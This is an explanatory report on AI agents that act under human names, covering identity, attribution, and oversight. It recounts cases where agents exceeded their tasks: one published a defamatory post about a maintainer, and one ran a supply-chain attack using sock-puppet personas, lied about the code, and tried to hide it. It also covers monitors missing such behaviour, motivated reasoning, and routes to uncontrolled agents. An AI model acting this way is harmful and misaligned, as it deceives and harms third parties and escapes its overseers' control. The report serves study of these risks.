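# AI agents that act under human names: identity, attribution and legal responsibility

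## What does it mean for an AI agent to act under a human identity?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent can read a message, look something up, send a reply and deal with whatever comes back. It does much of this through online accounts designed for people, with fields for a name, a photograph and a short biography. An agent that opens or borrows such an account can easily pass for a person. People who deal with it may then not know that it is software, whom to complain to, or whether anyone agreed to what it is doing.

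Researchers have not settled on a definition of an agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals by making decisions and acting on them with limited human supervision. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed criteria they could check to choose the 30 widely used products documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. A product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose among its tools, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle loosely worded instructions.

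### The people around an agent

Suppose a small chain of bakeries sells through a website. The owner pays a freelance programmer to maintain the site, and the freelancer sets up an AI agent for routine work. The agent has its own mailbox and its own account on GitHub, the site where programmers store code and propose changes to one another's projects. The GitHub account has the name Paul Harmon and a photograph of a man in his thirties. The agent traces a fault in the bakeries' delivery dates to a free software library, writes a fix and proposes it to the volunteer who maintains the library. When the volunteer doesn't reply, the agent emails them.

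The developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on. The freelancer is the operator, the person who started the agent and could stop it. The bakery owner is the principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Operator and principal are often the same person, but here they are different people, and the bakery owner may never have heard of Paul Harmon. GitHub and the mail provider are the platforms. The agent acts through their services, and they can close its accounts. The volunteer is an affected third party, who did not agree to this arrangement and sees only a name.

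Knowing the developer does little to identify the operator, because many unrelated operators rely on the same few suppliers. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Agents can also hand work to other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI. Several agents may therefore stand between the bakery owner and the volunteer, though the original principal is still a person or an organisation.

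### Four ways of using a human identity

Paul Harmon is an invented persona whose name and profile belong to no real person. Whether the name deceives GitHub depends on how the account was set up. Under the terms of service that took effect in April 2026, GitHub treats a real name as optional. It bars accounts that bots register but permits "machine accounts" for automated work if a human sets one up, accepts the terms, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. A freelancer who did all that has not misled GitHub about anything it requires. If the agent filled in the sign-up form by itself, the registration is false. Either way, the name and photograph suggest to the volunteer that a man wrote the fix and will read the reply.

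People have good reasons to write under names that are not their own, and NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity defines a pseudonym as a name other than a legal name. A pseudonym hides which person is writing, whereas an invented persona on an agent hides that no person is writing at all. Such a persona also takes little effort to make. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites the agent software OpenClaw, which keeps an agent's persona in an editable file called SOUL.md, so one operator could write fifty personas. If all fifty support the same proposal, they are sock puppets, extra accounts that one actor runs to feign independent support, and they mislead readers about how many people agree as well as who they are. NIST uses the term synthetic identity fraud for fabricating a person out of personal information to commit a dishonest act for personal or financial gain.

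Instead of inventing a persona, the freelancer could have given the agent a real person's account. If the bakery owner let it write from her own mailbox, the name would be real and its owner would have consented. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, in NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026), report that giving an agent one's own login has quickly become a common way to get it working, and they consider it a bad idea in every context. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while the rest run them on shared keys or on credentials inherited from human staff.

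Security specialists call it impersonation when an agent uses a person's credentials, even with that person's consent, because the service's records cannot distinguish the two. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent has limited authority and its own identity stays visible beside the principal's. People can disagree about how much the recipient of a message loses when the agent uses its owner's mailbox. A customer who gets an order confirmation in a bakery owner's name knows whom to call and probably does not care that software wrote it, but a friend who gets a letter of condolence from the same mailbox might care a good deal.

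Using a real person's identity without permission is the plainest form of deception. The agent might copy the name and picture of a programmer whom the volunteer already trusts, or log in with that programmer's stolen password. The volunteer is then wrong about who is writing, and the programmer, who may know nothing of it, gets the blame. A platform can compare a copied profile with the original account, whereas a stolen login produces records that implicate the programmer. An agent can also start with permission and then exceed it. If the bakery owner allowed the agent to sort her mail and it then writes to her landlord in her name, it is now using her identity without consent, and neither the mail system nor the landlord can detect the change.

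Many agents that are disclosed as AI also have human-sounding names. Salesforce, which sells software for building agents, recommends naming them and gives the examples of Eva, which answers customers of the company Engine, and Olive, a cooking assistant at the retailer Williams Sonoma. Nobody is deceived as long as the disclosure appears with the name, but it may not. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes HurumoAI, a company in which the journalist Evan Ratliff is the only human and the co-founders are agents called Kyle Law and Megan Flores, each with an email address. Someone who hasn't read the article and gets an email from Megan Flores will know that the sender is an AI only if the email contains a disclosure.

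A name may also blur responsibility without deceiving anyone. Krass reports on an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues with 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 31% of whom said they already frame AI as a teammate or employee. The researchers gave the managers documents containing errors and told them the author was an unnamed AI tool, a human colleague called Alex, or an AI team member called Alex-3. Overall, the label made little difference, and most of the gaps between groups were statistically insignificant. But among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees", those who believed they were checking Alex-3's work checked it 16% less intensively than those who were told it came from the unnamed tool. This is thin evidence, because it is a subgroup result from an experiment with little overall effect. In the interviews, one manager said that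 when the firm's agent Kevin gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. They all know Kevin is software, but they still direct the question to Kevin rather than to whoever deployed it.

### Three questions that come apart

The volunteer who received an email from Paul Harmon wants to know whether Harmon is an AI, who is behind the account, and what the agent was authorised to do. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

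If the email ends with a line saying that an AI agent wrote it, the volunteer knows what wrote it but still has no person to contact, because replies go to the agent. If the profile instead names the freelancer as the account's owner, the volunteer has someone to contact but cannot tell whether the freelancer or the agent wrote the message, or whether the bakery owner wanted it sent. GitHub allows several people to direct one machine account while its owner remains responsible, so the named owner may not have given the instruction.

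A request can carry valid permission and still leave the other two questions unanswered. Agents commonly act by presenting an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts as permission to do certain things. NIST points out that any person or program that obtains an ordinary token can use it. GitHub can therefore verify that the request carries permission to post without being able to determine whether it came from the agent, the freelancer or a thief.

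A token may also permit far more than the principal intended. The bakery owner wanted her delivery dates fixed. If the agent gets no reply and writes to forty other users of the library, urging them to pressure the volunteer, it will still pass every technical check. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent with valid credentials can exceed its mandate right after a service checks them. This may happen because the agent has read text containing planted instructions (an attack known as prompt injection), called a tool by mistake, or begun to behave differently after a change of model.

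Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, treats two of these questions as separate checks, "Who sent this?" and "What did the person allow?". He does not try to detect whether the visitor is an AI, because some agents will work inside a customer's ordinary logged-in session and may be indistinguishable from the customer. For those he relies on limits that apply to anybody, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation. This approach can meet much of a shop's or tax office's needs, but it would not satisfy the volunteer, who is deciding whether to spend an evening explaining a problem to Paul Harmon.

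### The vocabulary of identity

Identification means establishing which entity one is dealing with, usually through an identifier. NIST defines an identifier as a data object that only ever belongs to one entity within a given context. Harmon's user name is an identifier for an account.

Authentication is checking that an actor is who or what it claims to be, but in practice, as NIST describes it, the actor proves only that it controls an authenticator, such as a password or a security key, that is bound to the account. The freelancer and the agent both pass this check if they have the password. Linking an account to a real person takes a separate process, identity proofing, which relies on evidence such as a driver's licence. A service that asks only for a working email address has not done identity proofing.

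Authorisation is deciding what an authenticated actor may do. Attribution is establishing which agent took an action and which person or organisation it was acting for.

Writers on AI agents often switch between two meanings of accountability, both of which NIST lists. In computer security, it means that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity, which a good log might make possible. In the older sense, it means being answerable to a proper authority for loss or misuse. The second sense is more useful for the volunteer because it requires someone identifiable to explain the act, stop it and make good the harm. Tracing the act is a step towards that, but it can succeed without anyone being held answerable.

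"Which agent" can mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model (in the example, the developer's model), the configured agent (the Harmon set-up with its instructions and accounts), the running process (the copy running on the freelancer's server that night) and the delegated authority (the permission passed down from the bakery owner). The freelancer could run ten copies of the same set-up at once, all under the name Paul Harmon. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) draws slightly different distinctions, between what an agent is computationally, how it behaves, what cryptographic proof it carries, and who owns it or delegated authority to it. Ownership and delegation connect the agent to a human being, and they can't be found by inspecting the model.

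### Oversight as a matter of degree

"Without oversight" can describe very different arrangements. The freelancer might approve each step, so that the agent drafts the email but does not send it until the freelancer has read it. Or the agent might send the email and the freelancer review the log the next morning, when it is too late to stop the email but still possible to apologise for it. Or the agent might run unattended, with nobody looking at the log unless the bakery's site breaks, though the freelancer could still shut it down. In a fourth arrangement, someone can stop the agent, but outsiders cannot find out who. In the most extreme case, no operator can stop it.

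Engineers have long graded automation in this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels based on the user's role. At the first level, the user is an "operator" who directs all the work, a narrower meaning than the word has above. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant whose preferences the agent seeks, then an approver who steps in only when the agent is blocked or an action is consequential. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

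Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. The same agent could run at any of the five, and the freelancer could switch between them by changing a setting. Frequent requests for approval don't guarantee careful review, either. NIST warns of "consent fatigue," in which an agent that asks too often trains people to click "allow" without reading. The record then shows that a person approved the action, even though nobody really considered it.

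Each of the five levels includes a user who can at least switch the agent off, so none of them covers an agent that nobody can stop. The levels also do not show whether the operator is hidden, which is a separate matter from the agent's autonomy. Someone could approve every word that Paul Harmon writes and still be impossible to find. The volunteer cannot tell whether the operator is hidden but in control, has lost control, or has walked away. In any of these cases, the volunteer can ask GitHub to close the account, but that would not switch off the agent using it.

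## What have agents done under human names?

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and within hours the agent's account had published an attack on him by name. In July two AI-run GitHub accounts, miraholt31 and Lena Brandt, tried to persuade the maintainer of another project to accept malicious code. Both cases are unusually well documented, the first because Shambaugh investigated it himself, and the second because the agent was taking part in a government test and the testers had its transcripts.

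### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that keeps an agent's persona in an editable file. Its anonymous operator later described the arrangement in a statement that Shambaugh quoted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog. The agent had its own accounts and its own virtual machine (a computer simulated inside another one), which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything it was doing. Its job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and propose the fixes. The operator considered this a social experiment.

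The operator told the agent to set up scheduled tasks for almost everything, including checking for mentions of itself, finding new projects, proposing changes and answering comments. The agent also kept a blog about its work, so that the operator could follow it without exchanging messages. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". This user was an observer on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, but did not watch the agent very closely.

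The personality file began by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It also instructed the agent to hold strong opinions, push back against bullying by humans or AIs, and support free speech. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited only being an asshole and leaking private information. The last line invited the agent to revise the file as it learned who it was. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file looked. It contained no instructions to attack anyone, and he found none of the elaborate tricks that people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

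The account identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, and Shambaugh knew it was an AI before the attack appeared. Its GitHub user name was crabby-rathbun, and a reader commenting on The Shamblog traced the profile photograph to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. (OpenClaw users are fond of crabs and lobsters.) The name and face therefore came from a real person, though hardly anyone would have mistaken the agent for her. Nothing on the account showed who was running it.

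Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from the account's public record. It ran without a break for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. In the first eight hours, the agent proposed its change to matplotlib and Shambaugh rejected it. About eight hours in, the agent published a post of roughly 1,100 words about him. It had looked him up first, and it got facts wrong. Shambaugh calls the post defamatory and reads it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He drafted a public reply the same day. The agent posted an apology before the 59 hours were over, but the original post stayed online.

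The agent then kept proposing changes to other projects and blogging about them. When it reported to its operator that people were reacting badly, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional". Six days after the attack, the operator came forward. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down and asked GitHub to leave the account's pages up as a public record. The account became inactive soon afterwards. The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for those six days.

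Meanwhile, the magazine Ars Technica had covered the affair and printed quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh contrasted this with the agent's case. The more than 1,300 readers who commented on the magazine's statement knew whom to blame, but blaming MJ Rathbun would have had no effect.

### What rests on the operator's word

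Public records show when the account was active and what it posted. Almost everything about the human's role comes only from the operator, who said that nobody ordered the attack or read it before it was posted, that the operator's messages were five or ten words long, and that the agent switched between several companies' models. The evidence for the personality file is only slightly better. The agent had posted its own copy, which matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could also post to the agent's blog, so the match is weak evidence that the file is authentic.

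In one sentence of the statement, as published, the operator admits telling the agent what to say. That sentence comes between two denials and is almost certainly missing a "not". Other parts are easier to believe because they make the operator look bad. Someone making up an excuse would have had little reason to volunteer "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator also claimed not to know when two of the more combative lines, "Don't stand down" and the one about free speech, were added to the file or changed. If that is true, the agent may have rewritten its own instructions without the operator noticing, even though the file required it to report any change. The agent had used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have been influenced by what it read there. But the misspelling in "1st ammendment" suggests that a person wrote that phrase. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator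 wrote some of the lines and the agent added others.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one. In support of the last possibility, he cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

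These odds are Shambaugh's own estimate, and he was the agent's target. The 59 hours of activity are good evidence that software was doing the work, because no human posts at regular intervals for two and a half days. They are much weaker evidence that no human gave an order, since one typed sentence would have been enough and would have left no trace on GitHub. Shambaugh also points out that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like the work of a troll. That seems right, but without records from the operator's machine it is hard to justify lowering the 20% by much.

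Asking the agent didn't clarify who was responsible. In a GitHub comment, it rejected the argument that its operator was responsible, saying that the instruction from "MJ" to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers came only after the incident. It then identified MJ as crabby-rathbun, which is the agent's own GitHub account. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight.

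He also thinks people worry too much about which version is true. If the operator gave the order, personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. If the agent acted unprompted, agents on the open internet will sometimes attack people who obstruct them. The difference may indeed matter little to the person attacked, but it is central to establishing what the agent was authorised to do. Even by the operator's own account, the agent was told to respond how it wanted and not to ask, which authorised a great deal.

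### The AI Security Institute's test, July 2026

The second case began as a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government that measures, among other things, how much damage new models could do as hackers. It runs these tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find and retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tested seven models on two such ranges in 122 runs. Of these, 43 used Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only by invitation, and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

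AISI had connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. The prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and put several other systems off limits. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the prompt contained nothing about what the agents could do on the internet. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how, in some runs, agents on the newer, harder range received the instructions for the old one by mistake. These agents concluded that they could not reach the flag without going beyond the task.

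The evaluation started on 25 July. In one run, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for keywords from the exercise and found myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. Its developer had no connection to the test, but the developer's email address used a domain that the agent had seen in the range's records. From this coincidence, the agent inferred that taking over myNetwork would get it into the target system. It chose a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach the people who use it.

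The agent used the name miraholt31 to propose what looked like an ordinary crash fix but contained a hidden program that would install malware. It said it had done "a quick self-review" and considered the change ready. It used other invented names to email the developer and a second person who worked on the software, and some of the emails contained malicious files. It also filed a bug report in myPhotos, another of the developer's projects, with hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant.

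Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the problem and posted a public warning that the proposed change contained "a hidden malware dropper". He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with, hoping that activity on GitHub would impress employers. Reuters (2026) later interviewed him and checked his story against archived messages and emails.

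The agent replied as miraholt31 that nothing in the change downloaded or executed anything. A second user, Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used the program, then wrote that she had reviewed the code and found it clean. The agent, as miraholt31, thanked her for "the independent verification". Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post on the incident, reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning from the institute's technical report. The model planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

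Lena Brandt was a sock puppet meant to make Demir doubt himself, and for a while it worked. He told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He had been right from the start, but he had only his own reading of the code to go on, and what looked like two people were explaining in detail why he had misread it. He ran the code in an isolated environment (to which the agent briefly gained access) and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help assess it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion. The agent was also running on an Anthropic model, though a different one.

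The agent then tried to hide what it had done. It rewrote the history of the proposed change and said the malicious part was accidentally left over from private testing. It announced that it had corrected the mistake while replacing the malware with a new version, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). It also considered starting again under a new identity. The developer sided with Demir and closed the proposal "for security reasons".

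AISI learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes the team began reading the agent's activity, and it soon found the proposed change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute's timeline of the attack on myNetwork covers 34.5 hours. Demir's warning was public for part of that time, but it did not lead to the discovery, and nothing on the page connected miraholt31 with the British government.

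The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day, without naming Demir or the project. Demir was shocked when it contacted him. He told Reuters he had thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me". GitHub suspended the personas.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and neither involved deceiving a person. It used outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the range, and it exposed a server carrying attack code to the public internet, though the server never worked as intended. AISI recorded no unsanctioned actions by the other five models. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort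 by one agent, so the evidence about invented personas comes mainly from a single run.

Some agents also shared accounts, so an outsider would have seen one user with one name when several agents had been using the account. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes agents in separate runs that came across one another on GitHub and started to cooperate. One of them publicly posted its account details for the others, along with written rules for working together, and agents in later runs used them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left exposed.

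### Did the model know that its targets were real?

In August AISI could not tell, and described the evidence as mixed. The model's reasoning supported both interpretations. In one passage the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it went on treating the two developers as part of the exercise. The smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning also refused to continue at one point, on the ground that it would not assist with social engineering. AISI took the refusal as evidence that the underlying reasoning was deceptive.

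In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the question experimentally. They took the transcript at the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as long-running agents do to keep track of their work. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some trials, Mythos 5 continued the task from there while another program simulated the responses, so that nothing reached the internet. In others, it only answered questions about the situation.

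After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after sixteen edits. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

That is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake. If the agent had targeted the maintainer only because it believed the maintainer was a fictional character, good evidence to the contrary should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. They found, for example, that Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was itself an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file.

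One weakness of the experiments is that they were simulations. A model that suspects this may attack for that reason, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often. They also note that an instruction about what is off limits would normally come in the prompt, not in a summary of earlier work. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and behaviour remained in only three models, all of them Anthropic's.

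On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation because it had inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

The test conditions may partly excuse the agent's behaviour. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing filters. That is fair for the hacking, since the agent had instructions to break into things and nothing to hold it back. The personas are a little harder to explain, because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. However, nobody had forbidden it, and posing as somebody else is a standard technique among the human attackers whose conditions AISI was trying to reproduce. The wrong prompts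 probably made matters worse, though the institute found unsanctioned behaviour even in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

UK AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The incident shows that a model from mid-2026 could invent people and use them persuasively over many hours, and that its safety training did not prevent this. The incident is poor evidence of how an agent would behave in other work, such as handling a bakery's delivery dates.

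In the worst of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It did more damage than miraholt31 did, but Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no coordination between agents, both of which appear in AISI's transcripts. Anthropic searched about 481 million of its transcripts and found one further incident and nothing else as severe. AISI began scanning about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

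In August AISI also said it intended to bring in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, for an outside review. By the time of its follow-up study, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR. Anthropic has given METR access to its own four incidents under a separate agreement. Anthropic has also accepted that both security failures and the model's behaviour contributed to what happened at AISI, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports.

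### Operators, off-switches and victims

The operators of miraholt31 and MJ Rathbun turned out to be very different, but nobody on GitHub could have known that at the time. A week after finding out what its agents had done, AISI, the government laboratory behind miraholt31, published an account of it. MJ Rathbun's operator is still anonymous. Shambaugh found some clues to the person's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. In the last week of July, Demir knew less about miraholt31 than Shambaugh had known about MJ Rathbun, which had at least disclosed that it was an AI. AISI's involvement made no difference to Demir until the laboratory wrote to him.

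The two operators had also set different limits for their agents. AISI had authorised attacks only on a simulated network, so the campaign against myNetwork was unauthorised, although the prompt conveyed this poorly. MJ Rathbun's operator had set hardly any limits. The instruction "don't be an asshole" arguably ruled out the attack on Shambaugh, but the agent also had orders not to stand down, which could be read as conflicting with that instruction.

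Either operator could have stopped their agent at any time. AISI did so within an hour of the alert, but the alert came three days into the evaluation. It came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring on the runs themselves. If the agent had not sent traffic through Tor, AISI might have found out much later. MJ Rathbun's operator already knew about the bad reactions, because the agent had reported them and the operator had replied, but the agent kept running.

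The other parties had less control. According to its operator, each company whose models powered MJ Rathbun saw only part of what it did. GitHub could close accounts, and during AISI's test it suspended one for hosting malicious material, which the agent appealed. In both cases, the volunteers kept the code out of the software by refusing it, but they could not make the agents leave them alone.

The cases differed most in the deception involved. Demir was right about the code, but he thought he was arguing with two humans, one of whom had no stake in the matter. The argument would have ended immediately if each profile had identified the account as the same institute's AI agent. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI agent, but not whom to complain to. Knowing this didn't spare him the attack, but it did assure him that the 1,100 words were not the work of an obsessive human who might come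 after him in person.

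## How could such an agent go on acting with no human in control?

MJ Rathbun and miraholt31 each had an operator who could have switched them off, but an agent can still end up outside human control in at least four ways. The operator may stop paying attention. The operator may hide, so that the people affected cannot reach anyone. The agent may exceed its task while the operator believes it is doing something else. Or there may be no operator, because the agent runs on accounts, money and computing power that it obtained for itself. The first three have happened, but as far as is publicly known, the fourth has happened only in tests.

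### Operators who look away or hide

Suppose the freelancer who set up Paul Harmon takes a full-time job and forgets about the bakeries. The server rental and model access renew every month on a credit card, and a scheduled task starts the agent each morning. Paul Harmon will go on proposing fixes and answering email until the card expires. The agent needs no unusual ability to do this. The freelancer could stop the agent in a minute, but has to remember it first. The hosting company could shut down the server just as quickly, and the developer could refuse requests from the freelancer's account, but neither has much reason to look at a customer who pays on time and has drawn no complaints.

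Professional operators also lose track of their agents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts. Among them was a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The run was long over, so there was nothing to switch off, but for about seven months the company had not known what its agent had done. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories have tightened containment since the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

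A hidden operator still controls the agent, but nobody else can ask them to intervene. The hosting company and the model's developer can cut the agent off without learning the operator's name, but finding those companies takes time. A volunteer who gets an email from Paul Harmon can see that the agent uses GitHub and a mail provider, but not who rents out the server or supplies the model. An operator who switches between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's did, can also keep the agent running after one developer cuts it off.

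### Agents that exceed their task

The most detailed evidence on this route comes from Anthropic's September assessment of its own four incidents, because the company could restart its models from chosen points in the transcripts and change what they saw. All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by one outside supplier. The prompts said the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. They also didn't list the systems it was allowed to attack. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

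Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious package to the Python repository PyPI, reached the internet at around the 30th of its 1,881 actions and decided on the upload within the next 40. Anthropic then used replays to test what would have stopped it. Evidence that it was dealing with the real world hardly changed what the model did, as in AISI's experiments with the same model. A line stating outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet prevented the upload by the original route in every replay, but in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it.

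In another incident, the target machine shut down on schedule partway through the exercise. The agent, an unreleased research model, went looking for it and attacked neighbouring machines that belonged to unrelated companies. It stopped when it eventually recognised a real company's name. This was partly luck, since it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from that moment. But when Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model give up on a broken task without penalty, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

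So the agents persisted with the exercise, but there is no sign that they were trying to escape anyone's control. This fits METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which found earlier in the year that agents inside AI companies routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

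How often this happens is hard to estimate. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, did so in 33% and 31% respectively. The program running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't show how often an agent fixing delivery dates would act this way. Newer models don't always behave better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

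The operator can end such a run in seconds, but only if something alerts them to it. Anthropic tried its own monitoring software on the transcripts. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic's public models come with filters against hacking that would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, but it had left them off for these tests. PyPI took the malicious package down within an hour, but the agent kept running and was preparing a second package when its session timed out.

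### Why an agent would need a human name to support itself

An agent with no operator needs a machine to run on, a model, and money to pay for both. It often needs a phone number too, because many services send a code to one before they open an account. The companies that sell these things expect their customers to be people or firms, so many ask for a payment card and some for an identity document.

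Software has no legal name, so an agent that has to give one must use a real person's or make one up. If it uses its operator's name, the operator can be contacted. An invented persona has no documents or credit history, and may fail any check that asks for them. If the agent uses a stolen identity, the real owner may notice the charges. A company that checks identity can therefore turn an agent away without knowing it is an agent, because the customer has failed to prove who they are.

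To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency, but it never got a phone number. Eventually it found a provider with laxer requirements. It had taken 30 actions to get onto the internet, but it started trying email providers at about its 85th action and published the package only at about its 1,400th, so ordinary sign-up checks occupied most of its session. An agent can get around strict checks at several companies if it finds one lax company, at least when it needs only one account for one upload. An agent with rent to pay would face a harder problem, because it would need money every month.

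A hosting company can suspend an account within minutes of deciding to, and a developer can refuse the agent's next request. A payment company can decline the next charge, but that may not fall due for weeks. As with a hidden operator, the slow part is getting a complaint to whichever of them can act on it. These checks also miss an agent that breaks into someone else's computer and runs there, because it is nobody's customer and no one asks it for a name.

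### What the replication tests measured

Closing an account ends an agent only if the agent has no copy elsewhere. Researchers have therefore tested self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that cover obtaining a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. Some tasks involve identity, such as passing the "know-your-customer" checks that financial services carry out.

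AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves and keeping their access. These results may overstate the threat to identity checks, which come at the stage where the models were strongest, because AISI had simplified the tasks. A year later, Mythos 5, which was far better at hacking than any model in that comparison, could not get a phone number on the real internet.

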